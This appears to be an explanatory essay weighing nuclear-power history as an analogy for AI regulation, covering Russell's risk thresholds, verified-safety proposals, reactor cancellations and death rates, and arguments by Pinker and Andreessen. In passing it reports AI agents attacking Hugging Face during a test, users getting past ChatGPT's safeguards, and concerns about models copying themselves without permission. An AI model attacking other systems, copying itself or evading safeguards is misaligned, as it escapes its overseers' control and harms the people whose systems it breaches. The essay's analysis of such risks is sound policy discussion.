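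Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell, Tegmark and Bengio, have a more mathematical idea of safety by design. It requires a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a precise specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't. They want this because testing can miss a lot. For example, OpenAI and outside experts spent months evaluating the model behind ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

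But the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. The Castle Bravo scientists could have validly proved, from the mistaken assumption that lithium-7 was inert, that their bomb would stay within the predicted range. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that allow for uncertainty and err on the side of caution. This would help with quantities people know they are unsure about, but probably less with a reaction nobody has thought to include.

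### Proof before deployment

Russell also wants developers, whatever design they use, to show that the risk from a system is below a stated threshold before they release it. In September 2026 he told NDTV (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*) that he wanted "a barrier across the track" rather than marshals waving flags to slow the cars down.

He thinks the threshold should depend on the harm. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of an online session, records him suggesting that a system that impersonates a human once a month might be tolerable. In his 2025 testimony, he told the court that people would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year. He reached this figure partly by tightening his number for a meltdown, because extinction is worse. He also compared it with the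 natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives only about once in 100 million years. The NRC has a similar rule, under which nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death.

Russell is less careful about how far AI exceeds the threshold. In 2025 he said that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, and a few months later that they were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". He seems to have got the larger figures by dividing a total risk of 10 to 50% by 1 in 100 million per year, as if the whole risk fell in a single year. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% per year, which still exceeds the threshold by a factor of 100,000. But the 10% is a guess by people in the industry, and Russell testified that he couldn't say where such estimates came from. His argument doesn't depend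 on them, because he wants the developer to show that the risk is small.

One objection is that no developer can do this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, envisages limits on risk like those for jet engines and reactors, but says that current methods can't give strong assurances about the most advanced models and recommends more research. Engineers often make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes risk thresholds for AI but says that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's.

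Russell agrees with the objection and thinks it counts against the companies. He told Bello that regulators don't let a drug company skip testing a medicine because the tests are too hard, and that AI companies should hear the same answer: "Come back when you do know how". In his 2024 talk, Russell imagined an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, so the regulator asks for evidence of safety, and the breeders complain that nobody can give guarantees about a bird. Russell's answer is that the breeders chose to work with birds. AI companies likewise chose a technology that nobody can make confident statements about, and he said that this was not "the human race's problem".

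This is a convincing answer to the companies' excuse. If someone wants to impose a serious risk on other people, "we can't measure it" is a poor reason to let them. But the story assumes that somebody could build an aeroplane instead, and Russell admitted in the same talk that his own alternative wasn't ready to replace ChatGPT. His rule would therefore forbid the most advanced systems for an unknown length of time, and its supporters ought to defend it as a ban. He suggested that in the meantime people could have a narrower kind of AI, which would only choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof. He thought it would be reasonably easy to prove safe and could still be very valuable.

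There is also a problem with a threshold as low as 1 in 100 million, which Toby Ord and two colleagues described in 2010. Suppose a developer presents a proof that the risk is at that level, but one such proof in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million, a hundred times the threshold. Nobody could honestly claim to meet Russell's figure without also showing that mistakes in this kind of proof are extremely rare, and the physicists' record on lithium is not encouraging.

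Nuclear regulators managed without such numbers for a long time. The first large American nuclear power station opened in 1957, eighteen years before the Rasmussen report. They asked designers to list the worst accidents they considered credible and show that the plant could survive them. They also wanted containment and some distance from cities. These rules missed important failures, including the kind that happened at Three Mile Island, but they were much better than nothing.

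Russell's "red lines" would be a similar start. Since "safe" is too vague to prove, he would require developers to show that a system won't do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself without permission, helping terrorists make biological weapons or breaking into other computers. A rule that applied only at deployment wouldn't have covered OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face during a test. Nuclear licensing begins earlier, because the operator of a power reactor needs permission before loading fuel, even to test the reactor.

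## Does the history of nuclear power warn against too little caution or too much?

In the early 1970s the US government expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it ended up with just over 100. Worldwide, nuclear power's share of electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and had fallen to about 9% by 2024. Both people who want more caution with AI and people who want less cite this history.

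### Russell and Pinker on what the world lost

Russell told Pinker in 2020 that a nuclear engineer who worries about a meltdown isn't against electricity, according to a transcript published by the Future of Life Institute. He added that if developers neglect the risks of AI, people won't get the benefits, because they will reject the technology or lose the power to reject it. He called nuclear power an "object lesson". Reactors in France supply cheap and reliable electricity with little carbon dioxide, but he said that Chernobyl had shrunk the nuclear industry by a factor of ten or more.

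Pinker agreed about the loss and blamed fear for it. In his view, the real catastrophe was that other countries didn't build reactors as France had. He said that Three Mile Island killed nobody, that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, and that even Chernobyl killed fewer people than fossil fuels kill every day. He worried that talk of extinction would stigmatise AI in the same way.

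Russell and Pinker both think that accidents frightened people into no longer building nuclear reactors. Russell would have tried to prevent the accidents, whereas Pinker would have tried to calm the public. A country could sensibly do both, but the two men give opposite advice about whether to dwell on how a technology might fail.

Russell complicated his own lesson in his closing statement, when he said that voters in countries such as Germany and Italy had a case for giving up nuclear power. Even Japan's sophisticated industry had failed, he said, and running reactors with complete safety might be "beyond our capabilities". If so, more attention to risk wouldn't have preserved the benefits of nuclear power, and the lesson for AI would then be to give up the most dangerous systems rather than build them more carefully.

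His figure for the decline also needs correcting. The world's reactors produced over 50% more electricity twenty years after Chernobyl than in the year of the accident. Construction did fall about tenfold, from roughly 40 new reactors in 1976 to about three a year in the 1990s. But it had already dropped to about 16 a year in the five years before Chernobyl, so the accident can explain only the later part of the fall.

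### Deaths from electricity

Pinker's argument depends on nuclear power being much safer than the fuels people burned instead. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research site, has compared energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
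| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The figures for fossil fuels come from a 2007 study of European power stations, so they probably understate deaths from coal in countries with dirtier plants. They also leave out climate change.

The nuclear figure depends on how many people Chernobyl killed, which nobody knows. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* shows how the estimates vary with their assumptions. Michael Shellenberger, who campaigns for nuclear power, counts only deaths directly attributable to the accident and gets at most 200. A group of UN and other agencies estimated 4,000 deaths, but looked only at people in the most contaminated areas. Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated at least 27,000 cancer deaths among everyone the radiation reached. A Russian publication put the total at 985,000,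 partly by attributing every death among the clean-up crews to the accident.

Ritchie used about 430 deaths for Chernobyl and 2,300 for Fukushima, nearly all of the latter from the evacuation. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours in total. Replacing her Chernobyl figure with 4,000 raises the nuclear death rate to about 0.06 deaths per terawatt-hour, and 27,000 raises it to about 0.3. Even 985,000 gives a rate of about 10, which is higher than the rate for gas but less than half the rate for coal.

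Pinker's remark about daily deaths is nearly right too. In 2023 Jos Lelieveld and colleagues estimated that air pollution from all uses of fossil fuels kills about 5.1 million people a year, or 14,000 a day. Chernobyl killed fewer people than that daily figure by the UN's estimate, and about twice as many by Gronlund's.

In 2013, the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that without reactors, countries would have burned mostly coal, and they multiplied the roughly 65,000 terawatt-hours that reactors produced by around 28 deaths per terawatt-hour. The result depends heavily on which fuel reactors replace. For the decades up to 2050, they projected that nuclear power could save another 420,000 lives if it replaced gas and 7 million if it replaced coal.

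These numbers are strong evidence that people who feared reactors and tolerated coal had their priorities wrong. They don't show that the precautions were excessive, because they describe reactors that operated under those precautions. The New Atlantis argues that nuclear power's record depends less on the design of the reactors than on constant spending and attention, and calls operating one "more like managing an experiment than building a bridge". The Diablo Canyon plant in California, known for its safety culture, needs over seven times as many staff and consultants as a fossil-fuel station of similar output. Some of that effort may be wasted, but the death rates don't show how much.

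### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. They eventually cancelled every order placed after 1973. They had cancelled more than 40 reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident can't have started the decline.

Slower growth in demand for electricity caused much of the early damage to nuclear power. Americans' use of electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it in a decade. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth slowed to between 2 and 3%. A utility that supplied 100 units and planned for 7% growth would expect to need 97 more within ten years. At 2.5% growth, it would need only 28 more. Reactors took about a decade to build, so utilities were paying for plants they no longer needed.

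Construction costs were also rising. They roughly tripled, after adjusting for inflation, for reactors that utilities started between the late 1960s and early 1970s and finished before the accident. Regulation was one reason. A court ruled in 1971 that the government had to review each plant's effect on the environment, and regulators often changed safety requirements while plants were under construction. They had reasons for some of the changes. In 1975, for example, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled much of the emergency cooling.

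Three Mile Island then made things worse for plants already under construction. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and required many alterations. They also began to require evacuation plans, which gave local governments a way to obstruct a plant. On Long Island, a utility spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham reactor, but the county refused to help plan an evacuation. Chernobyl hardened the opposition, and the utility sold the plant to the state for one dollar before it had run commercially.

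The causes multiplied one another's effects, so the cost can't be divided into a separate share for each. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a nearly finished reactor when a new safety rule delays it by four years. At 5% interest the delay adds about $220 million, and at 10%, a rate utilities faced around 1980, it adds about $460 million. The difference arises only with both the rule and the higher rate, so neither is responsible for a definite share of it.

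Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that much of the rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules and poor planning each created some of that work.

### France and Germany

The oil crisis had the opposite effect in France, which generated about 40% of its electricity from oil. In March 1974 the government announced a huge programme of reactors. By 1990 the country had more than 50, which supplied about 75% of its electricity. France had one state-owned utility, one main builder and a few standard designs, whereas dozens of American utilities ordered plants of differing designs. French costs also rose, but much less steeply than American costs.

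France's experience suggests that accidents do not necessarily doom a technology, because French people heard about Three Mile Island and Chernobyl too. France built reactors quickly and at a tolerable cost. But the programme depended on a central government that gave opponents few ways to stop it, which makes it an awkward model for anyone who thinks the public should have a say. France also later lost the ability to build this way. Its one new reactor of this century, at Flamanville, took 17 years to connect to the grid and cost about four times the original estimate.

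Germany is a better example of what Russell and Pinker had in mind. After Fukushima, it closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, although a German government had first agreed on a phase-out in 2000. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil fuels replaced most of the lost output and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. As Russell would expect, an accident on the other side of the world changed Germany's plans. The reaction also did more harm than the reactors were doing, which fits Pinker's argument.

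The harm done by cancelling reactors is less certain in America. A large reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaces coal saves about 170 lives a year, and one that replaces gas saves about 20. American utilities burned far more coal in 1990 than in 1973, which suggests that many of the cancelled reactors would have saved lives. But because demand was growing so slowly, other reactors might have stood idle unless someone closed coal plants to make room for them.

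### Andreessen's case against precaution

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and now invests in AI companies, blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power. *Marc Andreessen for the Tough-Guy Techno-Right* (2023) quotes a passage from his "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, in which he writes that the principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power" and calls this perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. According to 404 Media, the manifesto also describes impeding AI's development as "a form of murder".

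Andreessen's account of the history is poor. The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, which largely concerned air and water pollution. American utilities were canceling reactor orders before many Americans had heard of the principle. In a conversation published as a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), Andreessen said that President Nixon had proposed 1,000 reactors and then created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which guaranteed that nobody would build them. But the commission opened in January 1975, under President Ford, when orders were already collapsing. The commission may better explain why utilities didn't resume ordering reactors than why they stopped.

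A better version of his argument is that governments were cautious about the wrong thing. They asked reactor builders to prove that their plants were safe, but exempted many old coal plants from new pollution limits. This resembles Wildavsky's complaint that refusing a new technology leaves people with the dangers of the old one. But it supports applying the same standard to both, not abandoning caution. A government that had also required proof that coal plants were safe would probably have built more reactors.

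The economist John Quiggin doesn't share Andreessen's enthusiasm for reactors or his dislike of precaution. Quiggin (2023) says nuclear power made sense in the 1990s but is now "a dead duck" because solar power has become so cheap. The world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as all existing reactors combined. (Panels don't work at night, so a gigawatt of solar produces only about a sixth as much electricity as a gigawatt of nuclear.) Cheap solar power reduces the harm nuclear caution will do from now on, but it came too late for people who died from coal smoke.

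Quiggin interprets the precautionary principle as a burden of proof on innovators, and thinks it suits some fields and not others. Few people would apply it to restaurant menus, but most accept it for medicines. His example of the principle working well is genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on precautions early and did research that found the resulting crops about as safe as ordinary ones. Pinker cites the same crops as an example of the harm done by exaggerated fear. Both may be right, since precautions in the laboratory can be sensible even if some countries kept restricting the crops after that research.

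Andreessen wants governments to regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself. A drug that AI designed would need the same approval as any other drug. This works where the danger comes from the use, but the danger of a nuclear reactor is in the plant, and people use its electricity safely. Regulators who looked only at uses would have had no reason to inspect reactors. Rules about uses would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

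### What AI would have to share with nuclear power

Andreessen's charge of murder is correct only if delay causes many deaths. Researchers can estimate the deaths from delaying nuclear power because they know how many people coal kills, but AI has no single rival technology to compare it with. Pinker pointed out that road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year and that self-driving cars could prevent many of those deaths. But most proposals for caution concern the most capable general systems, and pausing development of those needn't delay self-driving cars. A pause would therefore deprive people only of benefits that safer systems couldn't provide. The harm also depends on how long the delay lasts. Countries that stopped building reactors lost suppliers and skilled workers and found it hard to resume, while an AI company that paused for a year would probably still have its chips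 and most of its engineers.

The comparison of death rates also depends on a bounded worst case. One can add up the deaths from nuclear accidents and divide by the electricity because even Chernobyl was a finite disaster. Suppose some advanced AI would save a million lives a year but carried a small annual chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected deaths would equal the lives saved at a risk of

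1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000 per year

Someone who believes the risk is 10% over a century, or about 1 in 1,000 a year, should therefore reject this system despite its benefits. Andreessen's argument requires the risk to be below 1 in 8,000, and nuclear power's safety record can't show that the risk is that low.

The same calculation raises a problem for Russell, however. At his suggested limit of 1 in 100 million a year, the expected number of deaths is 80 a year. If the true risk were ten times higher, his rule would still forbid the system, and a million people a year would die to avoid an expected 800 deaths. He could reply that extinction also prevents every future generation from existing, so counting only people now alive understates the loss. That's a serious reply, but it makes the acceptable risk depend on how much weight one gives to people who don't yet exist.

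Finally, people could refuse nuclear power. A reactor needs a site, a licence and years of construction, and opponents can intervene at each stage. In 1978, before Three Mile Island, Austrians narrowly voted not to switch on a reactor that was already finished. Customers hardly noticed, because electricity from coal works just as well.

AI is much harder to refuse than nuclear power. American reactors took about thirty years to supply a fifth of the country's electricity, while ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. People use AI directly and would notice if it disappeared. They can also copy some models and run them on their own machines. Data centres are a partial exception because they need land and power, and local opposition has stopped some of them.

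Competition is also stronger in AI than it was in nuclear power. When America stopped building nuclear power stations, it didn't fall behind France in any way that alarmed its generals. Nuclear weapons are a closer match for AI in this respect, and public fear didn't stop countries from building them. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, the year of Chernobyl. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said that they would stop if everyone else did, according to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, but nobody has organised such an agreement.

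If the public can't easily refuse AI, Pinker and Andreessen have less reason to expect fear to stop it. But Russell also loses an argument that might have appealed to companies, because neglecting safety may not drive away their customers. The other half of his warning, that people may lose the power to reject the technology at all, still stands.

### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Academic work on AI governance mostly draws other lessons from nuclear history. For her 2025 review, Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language papers and reports. She kept those that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

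The remaining 43 works fall into four groups. Some study the years around the first atomic bomb. Toby Ord, for instance, notes that Soviet spies got into the bomb project despite its secrecy, and concludes that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work in the hope of keeping a lead. Others adapt ideas about deterrence. One proposes that rival countries could deter one another from seizing control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its infrastructure. A third group considers international bodies and treaties. Many of these writers doubt that inspectors could monitor software as they monitor uranium, so some would track advanced chips instead. The last group looks at domestic safety rules, such as requiring developers to show that risks are below a set level, reporting accidents and making operators liable for damage.

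None of these groups of studies is about why countries stopped building reactors. The studies of domestic regulation come closest, and Hatz describes them as quite optimistic that AI regulators can build on proven methods. Pinker and Andreessen would say those methods helped to stifle the nuclear industry. Anyone who proposes a nuclear-style regulator for AI should estimate the harm that nuclear regulation did as well as the harm it prevented.

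Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful for more than showing which nuclear policies wouldn't suit AI. Researchers can also use it to find concepts for thinking about rivalry, to learn which policies failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. In 1946, for example, the US formally proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but it is a precedent for discussing something similar for AI. Her conclusion seems fair, although a paper like this was likely to reach it, since people who think the analogy is useless are unlikely to draw detailed recommendations from it. She does discuss their objections, and she repeats a warning from two of the studies that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check how it would have gone otherwise.

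### Waiting for a Chernobyl

In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell says that the head of an AI company, whom he doesn't name, described AI as an arms race that no company could leave by itself. The executive reportedly thought that only government regulation could end the race, and didn't expect governments to regulate "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". He considered such a disaster "the best we can hope for", because without regulation a much bigger one would follow.

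Russell told Gilman the same story in 2026 and said the disaster might be a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks, or a pathogen that somebody engineers with AI. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars in today's money.

This is one person's account of a private remark, and Russell was ready to believe it because he had expressed the same fear in an earlier Financial Times column, which the NZ Herald reprinted. But by November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton was also warning of an AI "Chernobyl", as Kennedy (2026) reported in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*.

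Nuclear history only partly supports the executive's argument. Governments had licensed reactors for decades before Chernobyl. The accident did speed up international cooperation, and within five months countries had adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond. But the executive assumes that a frightened government will regulate well. After Fukushima, Germany closed reactors and burned more coal. He also assumes that people will be able to recover from the first great disaster.

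Governments may restrict AI even without a disaster. Gilman reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, three days after its release, because tests had shown it was alarmingly good at cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Gilman leaves open whether this was progress or a sign that officials act only while they are frightened. If the department had published a risk threshold beforehand, as bridge engineers do for ship collisions, outsiders could have checked whether the restrictions were lifted because the model had become safer or only because officials were less afraid.
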